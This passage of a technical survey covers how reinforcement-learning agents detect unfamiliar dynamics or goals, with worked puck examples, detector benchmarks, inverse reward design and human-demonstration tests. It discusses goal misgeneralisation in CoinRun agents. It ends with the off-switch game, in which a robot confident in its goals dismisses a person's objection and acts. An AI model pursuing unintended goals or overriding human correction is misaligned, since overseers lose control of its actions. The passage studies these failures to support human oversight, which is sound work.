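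A controller that keeps a system steady tends to produce poor data because it rarely varies its inputs. Choosing actions that both control a system and provide information about it is called *dual control*, which *Forward-looking persistent excitation in model predictive control* (2020) traces to work by Feldbaum in 1960–61. It also warns that insufficient excitation can let a controller's parameter estimates drift until the system oscillates in bursts.

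If the possible systems form a short list, the agent only has to excite the parts in which they differ. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, derive such a condition for linear systems and show that without it, some other system on the list can fit the data equally well. They also find that careful experiment design doesn't always help. In one of their examples, random inputs are as good as the best possible ones, but when they add d irrelevant inputs, random inputs put only 1/(d + 1) of their power into the one that matters.

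Experiments that are ideal for estimating θ can fail to reveal that a task is new. In *ASID* (2024), a robot explores to maximise the *Fisher information* about its hidden physical parameters. This quantity measures how sensitive the probability of the data is to those parameters. For the puck, a push of force a provides Fisher information of 4a² about θ. An agent limited to forces up to 1 can maximise it by pushing with force 1 every time, but it will then never discover the slope. To test its family of tasks, an agent needs actions whose results could contradict every member. Those actions may provide less information about which member is right.

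*Active fault diagnosis* applies the same idea to machines that may be broken. Passive methods look for faults in data from normal operation. Paulson points out that these data may be consistent with many faults, and that the control system's corrections can make the problem worse. Active methods inject an input that makes the faults visible. *Input design for active fault diagnosis* (Heirung and Mesbah, 2019) reviews ways to design such inputs. The active method in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) scores each control input by how well it would detect a fault and distinguish it from other faults.

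The passive approach remains common in robot learning. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses labelled, simulated failures to train a network to predict, from a robot's recent observations, which actuator has failed. Walking may already move the legs enough to reveal which actuator has failed, but the network can only identify the kinds of fault that were simulated.

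Some active methods can also recognise a fault that nobody listed. *Set-based state estimation and fault diagnosis of linear discrete-time descriptor systems* (2020) defines a *separating input* as one after which the possible outputs of any two candidate models don't overlap. If the observed output fits none of the models, the true dynamics lie outside the set. Suppose again that the puck's noise can never exceed 1 unit. A push of force a moves a training puck by at most 1.5a + 1 units and the slick puck by at least 2a − 1. These ranges don't overlap if a is greater than 4, so a single push of that strength is certain to expose the slick puck, whereas no number of unit pushes gave that certainty. But a push that strong slides the slick puck about 8 units, possibly past the end of the track.

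### When the experiment is the danger

Yawing an aircraft with a failed engine could make the situation worse. GalilAI adds to such risks because its search for a good experiment also takes place in the new environment, where it may have to try many manoeuvres before it finds the informative one.

One reply is to allow only experiments that pass a safety check. Naveed and colleagues propose a planner that pairs each informative manoeuvre with a backup plan. It first rejects pairs that it can't verify as safe under the remaining uncertainty about the system, then pairs that would exceed a budget for exploration. From the remaining pairs, it chooses the one whose manoeuvre should reduce the uncertainty most. If no pair passes, it continues with the plan it verified earlier. They demonstrate the planner on a quadrotor with uncertain drag and on a racing car with uncertain tyre grip.

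However, the check assumes that the true parameters lie in a known set, and a test for novelty is needed because they may not. Suppose the track ends 3.2 units away and the safety check ignores noise. A push of force 2 is safe for every training puck, since none slides more than 3 units, but the slick puck would slide 4 units, so it falls off the end. The designer therefore has to check safety over a wider range of θ than the training family covers. Allowing for every θ up to 3 limits the force to about 1, which is still enough to detect the slick puck in about nine pushes. Allowing for θ up to 6 halves the force again and quadruples the number of pushes needed.

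Operators of process plants accept a similar compromise when they test emergency shut-off valves. They move a valve only part of the way, which reveals some kinds of failure without halting production. They still have to close it fully from time to time, because the partial test misses some faults.

If experiments are safe but use scarce resources, the agent can ration them. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, give the example of a battery-powered intruder detector with a low-power motion sensor and a camera that uses more power. Their algorithm starts with the better experiment, switches to the less demanding one when the evidence points away from a change, and switches back when the evidence for a change rises again or after a set number of observations. It can keep use of the more demanding experiment below any chosen share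 of the time before a change, and its worst-case average detection delay is at most a fixed amount longer than if it always used the best experiment. They also study a version in which the observer performs no experiment for part of the time before the change. An agent could likewise push only some of the time and still notice when its puck turns slick.

Lubenia and Banerjee assume the agent knows which experiment is best. When it doesn't, it can learn this as it experiments. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, describe a detector that can observe only one of several data streams at a time. It gradually concentrates on the most informative streams while staying within its limit on false alarms.

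An agent can do part of the search in simulation. It can compare its training tasks with imagined faults, find the actions that separate them best, and carry out only those actions in reality. This removes most of the trial and error, but a fault that nobody imagined may need a different experiment, and the agent can't confirm that the experiment is safe using a simulator that lacks the fault. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that an agent could hand control to a human operator once it detects novelty. An operator could also step in earlier and inspect the underside of the puck without pushing it.

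An agent doesn't need to experiment to find out about a change in dynamics that makes no difference under its current behaviour, because the change does no harm under that behaviour. An agent that never pushes the slick puck loses nothing by mistaking it for an ordinary one. This argument doesn't cover changes of goal. A change that does make a difference can be hard to detect and still do harm. At force 0.2, the slick puck slides only 0.1 units further per push than the slickest training puck, but the excess adds up to 23 units over the 230 pushes before detection. At force 1, the excess is 0.5 units per push but adds up to only 4.6 units before detection. Gentle pushes are therefore safer if the danger is a single long slide, but worse if small errors accumulate.

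The harmless case also ends as soon as the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose an agent has made 50 pushes of force 0.2 without an alarm and now needs to push with force 2. If the puck were slick, those pushes would have provided only about 1 nat of evidence against the family, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence about what a strong push will do. About ten pushes of force 1 would be a better test, and each would overshoot by half a unit rather than the full unit at force 2.

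## How well do existing detectors notice changed dynamics?

Existing detectors for reinforcement-learning agents mostly learn from recordings what normal behaviour looks like. Researchers usually train an agent, record it in its normal environment, fit a model to the recordings, and set an alarm threshold using further recordings from that environment. The detectors differ in which parts of a recording they use and how they turn those parts into a score.

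### Single states and single transitions

The simplest detectors score one state at a time. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a state is from the average normal state, allowing for how much each variable usually varies and which variables vary together. A *kernel density estimate* places a smooth bump on every recorded state and gives a high score to states where the sum of the bumps is small. On the track, both would flag a puck in an unusual position regardless of how it got there.

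A more direct way to detect changed dynamics is to predict the next state and measure the error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023) introduced the standard example, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). PEDM trains several neural networks to predict a probability distribution over the next state from the current state and action. It then draws several samples from each network's distribution. The score is the squared distance between the real next state and the nearest sample.

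Using the nearest guess prevents false alarms from ordinary noise, but it can hide moderate changes. Suppose PEDM has learned how a puck with θ = 1 slides and makes 100 guesses for a push of force 1. If the puck slides 2, which is two standard deviations above the average, the nearest guess is typically only about 0.05 away. If it slides 3, the nearest guess is about 0.75 away.

The same approach works with a *world model*, a network that an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. The score is then the difference between the predicted state and the actual one. If the model predicts camera images, an unexpected coat of green paint can raise the score just as an unexpected slide can, so the score may mix the two kinds of novelty.

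Prashant and colleagues measure a reconstruction error instead. They train five *conditional variational autoencoders*, networks that compress the next state into a short code and rebuild it, with the current state as an extra input. These networks rebuild common transitions accurately and rare ones poorly. They don't need the action as an input if the policy always chooses the same action in a given state. Prashant and colleagues set the alarm threshold by ranking the errors from further normal runs, a technique from *conformal prediction*. The alarm goes off when all five errors reach the threshold.

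They present this as a guarantee on the share of novel transitions the detector catches, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Normal recordings can't be used to measure the errors an unknown fault will produce, so the guarantee has to assume that those errors are at least as large as normal ones. With a single network and a guaranteed detection rate of 95%, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the normal errors, so 95% of normal transitions also exceed it. An alarm that went off at random on 95% of steps would catch just as many novel transitions. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces false alarms but can make the detector miss more faults. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate.

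Their AUROC scores are more informative because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. When the researchers changed physical parameters such as gravity or mass in four simulated tasks, their detector scored between 0.70 and 0.86, and PEDM scored between 0.63 and 0.85. They drew the new values from ranges that included the normal value, so some of the test episodes would have been hard for any detector to tell from training episodes.

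### Patterns over several steps

Some changes show up only over several steps. Suppose the puck's noise keeps its standard deviation of 0.5 but starts to come in runs, so that one long slide usually follows another. Each slide still looks normal by itself.

Nasvytis and colleagues designed a detector called DEXTER for such changes. It takes a window of the last ten values of each state variable and computes hundreds of statistics from it, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An *isolation forest* then repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits are needed to separate the new window from the normal ones. Unusual windows need fewer splits. DEXTER averages the resulting scores over all state variables and ignores the actions. A variant, DEXTER+C, adds up how far the score exceeds its normal average at each step, so a series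 of mildly unusual windows can also raise the alarm.

Nasvytis and colleagues compared DEXTER with PEDM on two sets of tests. In one, they disturbed the agent's actions, changed its body mass or applied outside forces. In the other, they made the noise correlated over time without changing its size. The table shows averages of the AUROC scores they report.

| Change | Settings | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
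| Severe change to actions, mass or forces | 10 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Minor change to actions, mass or forces | 10 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Noise in observations becomes correlated | 18 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Noise in the state itself becomes correlated | 12 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

PEDM is better at detecting large jumps, and DEXTER is better at detecting small or drawn-out changes. Surprisingly, DEXTER did worse on severe changes than on minor ones. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to the window of data DEXTER needs, and suggest combining the two detectors.

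*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two. The first is the average of each variable over the last ten steps. The second measures how similar the latest value is to the others in the window, using exp(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of the squared differences and σ is a width the designer tunes. On correlated noise, DEEDEE scored higher than DEXTER in 16 of 24 settings and tied in one. It trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

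But DEEDEE scored only 0.65 to 0.72 on severe changes to a simulated robot arm, whereas PEDM reached at least 0.95 on four of the five. Since DEEDEE doesn't use the actions, it also can't distinguish a slicker puck from a harder push.

### Nine faults on LunarLander

In the OOD-RL-Bench paper of July 2026, Mittag and colleagues compare eight detectors on the same nine faults in LunarLander, a simulation in which the agent lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. Each fault starts a third of the way through a 500-step episode. The AUROC compares each later step with the same step of a fault-free episode. For each fault, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC and the average number of steps it took to raise an alarm. A missed fault counts as a delay of 334 steps.

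| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled across time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted and more variable | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Engine command sticks | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
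| All changes in state scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Scaling increases gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Scaling only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

The first three corruptions were almost perfectly detectable, with scores of at least 0.998. Delayed readings were much harder to detect because each one is a normal state from a few steps earlier. An observation fault can therefore be harder to detect than a change in dynamics.

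The fault tied to the main engine had the lowest score, but this may partly reflect how often the engine fired. The benchmark labels every step after onset as abnormal, including steps when the engine is off. If the engine fired on a fifth of the steps and the fault had no lasting effects, a detector that recognised every affected step would still have to guess on the rest, and its AUROC would be only 0.6. Mittag and colleagues later excluded this fault from their LunarLander tests because at least one agent used the action tied to the fault on fewer than 20% or more than 80% of normal steps.

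PEDM ranked abnormal steps well but raised its alarms very late. Its threshold was the highest score on a set of normal recordings, and most abnormal scores stayed below that until late in the episode. An operator who needs time to intervene might prefer a simpler detector that computes basic statistics over a window of recent states. On scaled dynamics, this detector had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 but raised the alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM.

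### Do changed dynamics show up in the states?

In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six environments, including three simulated walking or running robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They also introduced ACTI, which uses two networks. One predicts the change in state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the reverse change from the next state and the same action. ACTI compares the transition's probability under the two networks, measures how far the result is from its normal value at that point in the episode, and averages that deviation over the last 20 steps.

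ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. Its lead was larger for the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM 0.827. A version of ACTI with only the forward network had a similar AUROC and raised alarms about two steps earlier, so Mittag and colleagues recommend leaving out the backward network. Averaging over 20 steps mattered more than the backward network, raising ACTI's AUROC for medium-strength faults by 0.040 compared with scoring each step separately.

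Removing the actions from both networks lowered the AUROC by only 0.010 and delayed alarms by about six steps. The averages cover only the four faults that met the researchers' criteria in all six environments. Three of those faults corrupt observations, and the fourth is a stuck actuator. The 0.958 and the 0.010 therefore mainly reflect corrupted observations, and the small drop is weak evidence that actions matter little for detecting changed dynamics.

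Mittag and colleagues report separate results for scaled dynamics and the fault tied to one action, from the environments where the faults met the criteria. The table includes STI, which is ACTI without actions.

| Environment and fault | Mahalanobis distance | Time-series features | STI | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, scaled dynamics | 0.545 | 0.723 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
| Acrobot (a jointed pendulum), scaled dynamics | 0.537 | 0.621 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
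| Breakout, scaled dynamics | 0.835 | 0.917 | 0.890 | 0.727 |
| Acrobot, fault tied to one action | 0.501 | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Breakout, fault tied to one action | 0.419 | 0.586 | 0.897 | 0.600 |

These results are evidence against a sharp divide between detectors for observations and detectors for dynamics, because changed dynamics usually take the agent to different states. In Breakout, even a detector that measures how far single states are from normal detected scaled dynamics better than PEDM did. Similarly, kernel density detected the stuck engine command on LunarLander best because the spacecraft soon drifted into unusual states, not because it had identified an engine fault.

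But this indirect route isn't reliable. On LunarLander and Acrobot, single states revealed almost nothing about scaled dynamics, while STI did about as well as PEDM. STI isn't given the action, but it compares each state with the next, so it can detect that the change between them is wrong. For these faults, looking at transitions instead of single states helped more than adding the action.

Actions probably added little because a network could usually infer them from the state. Apart from a small amount of random exploration, the agents almost always chose the same action in the same state. Mittag and colleagues suggest that actions would matter more for agents with more varied behaviour. Suppose, for example, that a detector has learned how a puck with θ = 1 slides, the agent chooses force 1 or 2 at random, and the slick puck replaces the original. Scoring single slides by distance alone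 gives an AUROC of about 0.85. Subtracting the distance expected for each force raises it to about 0.96, ten times the gain in the November study. If the force depended only on the puck's position, a detector could infer the force from the position.

### Detectors that know only one environment

The larger problem for an agent trained on a family of tasks is that these detectors learn what is normal in a single environment. In their cart-pole test, for example, Prashant and colleagues counted any change to the pole's mass or length as novel. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied these same hidden parameters to create a family of tasks. Many of the alarms that counted as correct in Prashant and colleagues' test would be false alarms for an agent trained on that family.

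In the July benchmark, Mittag and colleagues multiplied every change in LunarLander's state by a constant and measured how PEDM's AUROC depended on the constant. The same multiplication would turn a puck with θ = 1 into one with a larger θ, so the table also shows whether that puck would belong to the family with θ from 0.5 to 1.5.

| Changes in state multiplied by | PEDM's AUROC | Equivalent puck |
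|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | In family |
| 1.3 | 0.714 | In family |
| 1.6 | 0.826 | Out-of-family |
| 1.9 | 0.882 | Out-of-family |
| 2.2 | 0.927 | Out-of-family |

The score rises steadily and doesn't jump at the edge of the family, because PEDM measures only the distance from one normal environment and isn't given any information about where that edge is.

More data can make these false alarms more common. Suppose a detector learned from a puck with θ = 1, averages the slide over ten pushes of force 1, and uses a threshold that gives 5% false alarms on that puck. It would raise an alarm for about 40% of the pucks in the training family. If it averaged over 100 pushes, with the threshold reset to give 5% false alarms, it would raise an alarm for about 80% of them, because it could detect smaller differences from θ = 1. The detector comparisons in this section don't include any unseen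 tasks from a training family, so they don't measure how common such alarms would be in practice.

One fix is to train the detector on recordings from every training task. With a threshold that gives 5% false alarms across the family, the ten-push average would still detect the slick puck about 99% of the time. But pooling the recordings discards the information about which slides came from the same puck. A one-step predictor trained on all the pucks would accept both average slides of the puck on the sloping track. A level-track puck with θ = 1.3 could produce the slide of 1.3 units with force 1, and a different one with θ = 1.05 could produce the slide of 2.1 units with force 2.

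### Adapting before testing

A better remedy is to let the detector adapt to the current task first and then test the prediction errors that remain. For the puck, the detector would estimate θ from the slides so far, predict the next slide, and score the difference between the predicted and actual slides. An ordinary puck with an unfamiliar θ would cause errors only until the estimate settled. For more complex tasks, a meta-RL agent's task code could be an extra input to a predictor such as PEDM.

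How the detector adapts matters. The table shows the average size of the prediction error, ignoring noise, when the agent alternates pushes of force 1 and −1, after the estimate has settled.

| Puck | No adaptation, θ fixed at 1 | θ estimated between 0.5 and 1.5 | θ estimated without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puck, θ = 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Slick puck, θ = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sloping track, θ = 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

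The detector flags the ordinary puck if it can't adapt, and misses the slick puck if it can adapt without limit, because it learns to predict that puck perfectly. Only the version that keeps θ within the family's range accepts the ordinary puck and flags both novel ones. A learned task code has no such built-in limits, so the designer would have to restrict it to values that occur for training tasks, or check separately whether it has left that range.

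Adaptation also takes time. Before the first push of force 3, uncertainty about θ gives the predicted slide a standard deviation of 1. After ten such pushes, the standard deviation falls to about 0.52, close to that of the noise alone. A threshold suited to the later predictions would cause many false alarms at the start, so the detector has to allow larger errors until it has a good estimate of θ.

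The designer must also choose how quickly the detector discards old data. If it keeps everything, a routine swap from a puck with θ = 0.8 to one with θ = 1.3 looks like a fault. A detector that uses only the latest push can keep refitting the puck whose θ jumps at every push, and so fail to flag it, even though no training puck behaves that way. A compromise is to allow a new estimate when the data suggest a swap, but to treat frequent swaps as evidence of a new task. This requires knowing how often swaps normally occur.

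Two methods described earlier test parts of this remedy. GalilAI infers a task code before it tests for novelty, but it has to run its own experiments to do so. LUMA, the learned Gaussian process, scores all the points from one task together, but its detection tests used only curves, not an agent whose actions affect what it observes next.

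## How can an agent tell that the goal is outside its family?

An agent that still receives rewards after deployment can use them to detect a new goal, much as it uses slides to detect new dynamics. Suppose that in training the hidden mark was always between 1 and 3 on the track, and the reward was minus the puck's distance from it. The mark is now at 5. Stopping at 3 gives a reward of −2, which a mark at 1 would also give. Stopping at 1 then gives −4, which no mark between 1 and 3 could produce.

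Without rewards, the agent can't detect the moved mark from its transitions, so it needs evidence from another source, such as the people it works for. An agent may also have learned the wrong goal, and it may not be able to tell that from its own data either.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then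 moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), used the same amount of training. Its agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline that moved right with random jumps collected it in 55.50%. Most of the coins the agent collected therefore probably lay in its path.

Langosco and colleagues also worked out how to distinguish this failure from incompetence. In a small grid world, they compared how probable a path was under a mixture of goal-seeking agents and under a mixture of simple mechanical policies. The probability that the path came from a goal-seeking agent was 0.9999 whether the policy went to the right square or the wrong one, and 0.07 for a policy that wandered. The measure detects competence but not whether the goal is correct, so their definition of goal misgeneralisation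 also requires a low reward, and an observer has to know the reward to apply it.

The agent's estimates of future reward did not reveal the problem either. The CoinRun agent had a second network, the *critic*, that predicted how much reward would follow from each state. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had also learned a different goal from the network that chose the agent's actions. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's values were highest just before the wall. A disagreement like this could be a sign that something is wrong, but it would not appear if both networks had learned the same wrong goal.

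More varied training helps if it separates the intended goal from competing goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. In a replication by Shah and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Varying the position was less effective in a maze game where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

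These fixes require the designer to know which coincidence to break. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates part of the search by favouring training levels with high *regret*, where the agent scores far below the best possible score. An agent that runs to the end of the level has no regret when the coin is there and a lot when it isn't, so training shifts towards levels that expose the mistake. Choosing levels with the lowest expected score can fail, because some levels offer a low score to any agent. The regret method still needs a correct reward during training and a generator that can produce levels where the goals lead to different behaviour.

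Another approach adds a check when the agent plans. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and use an estimator to reject bad ones, and reports that this reduces goal misgeneralisation. Checking whether the agent can reach a target wouldn't have helped in CoinRun, though, because the end of the level is easy to reach.

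*CoinRun* also describes an agent called ACE that kept learning on the test levels without any reward information and did go for the coin. ACE could learn from these levels that the coin was not always at the end of the level, but not whether the designers wanted it to reach the coin or the end. Its preference for the coin must therefore have come from assumptions built into the method. Those assumptions were right here, but in another game the end of the level might be the intended goal.

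### Which goal defines the family?

The same ambiguity affects the definition of the training family. Suppose the puck's mark is visible, and a wooden block stood beside it in every training task. After deployment, the mark is at 1 and the block is at 3, and the designer wants the puck at the mark. This is a familiar task with an unusual image if the training goal was to reach the mark, but a new task if the goal was to reach the block. The behavioural criterion compares rewards in every state, but training produced no rewards for states in which the mark and the block were apart. An alarm for new inputs could detect the unusual arrangement, but not determine where the agent should stop.

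Watching people doesn't help either if they act only in situations where the goals coincide. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a version of this for an assistant that infers a person's goal from one action. If every action that is best for the true goal is also best for a rival goal, the assistant's confidence in the true goal stays below certainty, however rational the person is. Suppose two goals are equally likely, one has a single best action, and the other has two best actions that include it. Seeing the shared action raises the probability of the first goal only to 2/3. If both goals have exactly the same best actions, as when the block stands beside the mark, the probabilities don't change, even after many demonstrations.

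Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent should keep all such goals in play. They treat the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, not as its definition. Let w* stand for the weights of the true reward, w̃ for the weights that the designer wrote, and φ(ξ) for the features of a trajectory ξ, such as the time spent on grass. They assume that

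P(w̃ | w*, training environment) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)]),

where the expectation is over the trajectories that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Designers are therefore likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w*.

In the main example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, but forgets that there might be lava. Since the training map has no lava, the weight on lava drops out of the formula, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. The posterior therefore represents the robot's uncertainty about whether lava is bad. The robot samples many possible rewards from the posterior and plans for the worst of them, which leads it around the lava. On test maps with 5% lava, this robot entered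 lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also did better when it had no lava sensor and had to use 50 raw measurements per square, though the problem became much harder when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that could recognize only the three familiar kinds of terrain.

Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. With the mark at 1 and the block at 3, a cautious robot that wants to be close to its goal would stop the puck at 2, one unit from each. Asking the designer would be better, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be important. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gets more information at the design stage by having designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and inferring the true reward from all of them. Here, one environment with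 the mark and the block in different places would be enough to show which of them is the goal.

Inverse reward design starts from the goal the designer wrote and considers every goal in its prior that explains that choice equally well, but it can't consider goals outside the prior. If the robot saw each square only as a mixture of red, green and blue, then no weighting of the three colours might match what the designer wanted. The follow-up paper *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes a prior over a space of true rewards. Neither method tests whether that space contains a good enough goal.

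### Testing goals against a person's behaviour

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed such a test for robot arms. Their robot considers a set of cost functions

C_θ(x) = θ·Φ(x),

where x is a trajectory, Φ(x) is a list of its features, and θ gives the weight of each feature (here θ describes the goal, not the puck's friction). The features in their demonstration experiments were the arm's speed, the cup's distance from the table and its closeness to a laptop. The robot assumes that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually choose trajectories with low cost but sometimes make mistakes:

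P(x | θ, β) = exp(−βC_θ(x)) / ∫ exp(−βC_θ(x̄)) dx̄.

When β is 0, the person acts at random, and when β is very large, the person always chooses the best trajectory. Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead let the robot learn θ and β together, starting from a joint belief b(θ, β) and updating it by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) b(θ, β).

If some θ explains the person's behaviour well, the robot assigns high probability to that θ together with a high β. If no θ does, the person's behaviour seems almost random under every goal the robot considers. The robot can therefore flag that the goal may be outside its family when the most probable β is below a threshold for *every* θ. The weights in θ need a fixed overall size, because doubling them all and halving β would give the same predictions.

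Suppose the puck's agent knows about marks from 1 to 3, and a person moves the puck by hand to 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1. If the cost is the squared distance from the mark, the best-fitting β is 1 divided by twice the average squared error. For the closest known mark, at 3, the average squared error is about 4, so β is about 0.12, and it is lower for every other known mark. If the person had moved the puck to 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, a mark at 2 would give β = 75. With β fixed, a posterior over marks would have settled on 3 in the first case, just as the posterior over friction settled on 1.5 for the slick puck.

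### What the robot-arm experiments found

Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. They told the participants what to aim for and then examined what the robot would have inferred.

| What people aimed for | Did the robot's model include it? | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct goal with high β for 10 of the 12 people, and a moderate β from all demonstrations together |
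| Keep the cup away from the person's body | No | Low β for every goal |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some single demonstrations gave high β for avoiding the laptop, but all 12 together gave low β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from a single demonstration, correct from all 12 |

In the third case, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot had a convincing but wrong explanation. In the fourth case, by contrast, the robot's model included the right goal, but people's behaviour looked noisy because most of them lowered the cup gradually. According to the robot's cost function, the best path was to lower it at once and keep it just above the table.

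Working through many possible goals and values of β is too slow when a person pushes the arm while it is moving. For such corrections, the robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Let ‖u‖ be the size of the actual push, ‖u*‖ the size of the smallest one, k the number of dimensions of the push and λ the assumed cost of effort. The estimate is

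β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Suppose the robot knows only about the cup's height, and a person pushes with a force of 3 downwards and 4 sideways. The total force is 5, but the downward force of 3 alone would have lowered the cup just as much. The difference between the squares of these forces, 25 − 9 = 16, gives a low β̂, which suggests that the person wanted something besides a lower cup.

Bobu and colleagues used recorded pushes from 12 more people to learn how β̂ differs between corrections that the robot's features can explain and those they can't. The robot then scales each change to θ by the probability that its features explain the correction, so it hardly changes θ when that probability is low.

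They tested this in a user study with 12 participants and four tasks. In two tasks, the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. When the feature was missing, the new method had significantly lower regret than a standard method with fixed β (p = 0.001), where regret measured how far the features of the robot's trajectory were from those of the desired one. The standard method wrongly changed the weight on distance from the table when people were only trying to keep the cup upright. When the feature was present, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly.

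The last result makes sense, because the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing and doesn't discover the missing goal. The study was small, and 10 of the 12 participants had a technical background. The researchers showed participants the desired trajectory beforehand, so the study didn't test how well the method handles people's own, less clearly defined preferences.

### When a missing goal looks like noise

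Bobu and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest limitation is that when the real goal is missing from a robot's set, another goal may still fit the person's input fairly well, and the robot may mistake the remaining error for slight noise. This becomes more likely as the set grows, because some goal in a large set will fit almost any single demonstration. The same trade-off appeared with friction, where a more flexible family made new tasks harder to detect.

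More input can help if it is varied. Suppose the person wants the puck next to a cup that the agent's model ignores. If the cup is at 1, the person moves the puck to 1, and a mark at 1 explains this perfectly. Ten more demonstrations with the cup in the same place would only make the agent surer of that mark. But if the cup then moves to 3 and the person moves the puck there, no single known goal explains both placements. The best mark for the two is at 2, with an error of 1 unit each time, and β falls to 0.5. The agent can therefore learn most by asking for demonstrations in situations that differ from earlier ones, as it did by varying its pushes when the question was about dynamics. Bobu and colleagues say that more work is needed on how to ask for such varied input.

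A low β doesn't prove that the goal is missing, either. The person may be clumsy, or may make mistakes that the noisily rational model doesn't describe. The agent can conclude only that its goals and its model of people don't jointly explain what it saw. The method can't show which is wrong, and more data won't necessarily help.

### Does uncertainty about goals make an agent defer?

A missing goal matters for safety because one proposal for keeping AI systems under human control relies on the systems being uncertain about their goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 7 on average. If the person would stop the action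 only when it is harmful, the harmful case counts as 0 and waiting is worth 9, so the robot gains 2 by letting the person switch it off. The paper proves that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The gain from waiting disappears as the robot becomes certain of the action's value. If every goal in its model gives the action a value of 10, waiting gains nothing. If the robot also thinks people stop good actions by mistake 5% of the time, waiting lowers the expected value by 0.5, so the robot would rather act at once. Suppose the person objects because the action would knock over a cup of coffee, and no goal in the model takes coffee into account. The robot may still be unsure which of its goals is right, but since they all give the action a high value, it treats the objection as a mistake.

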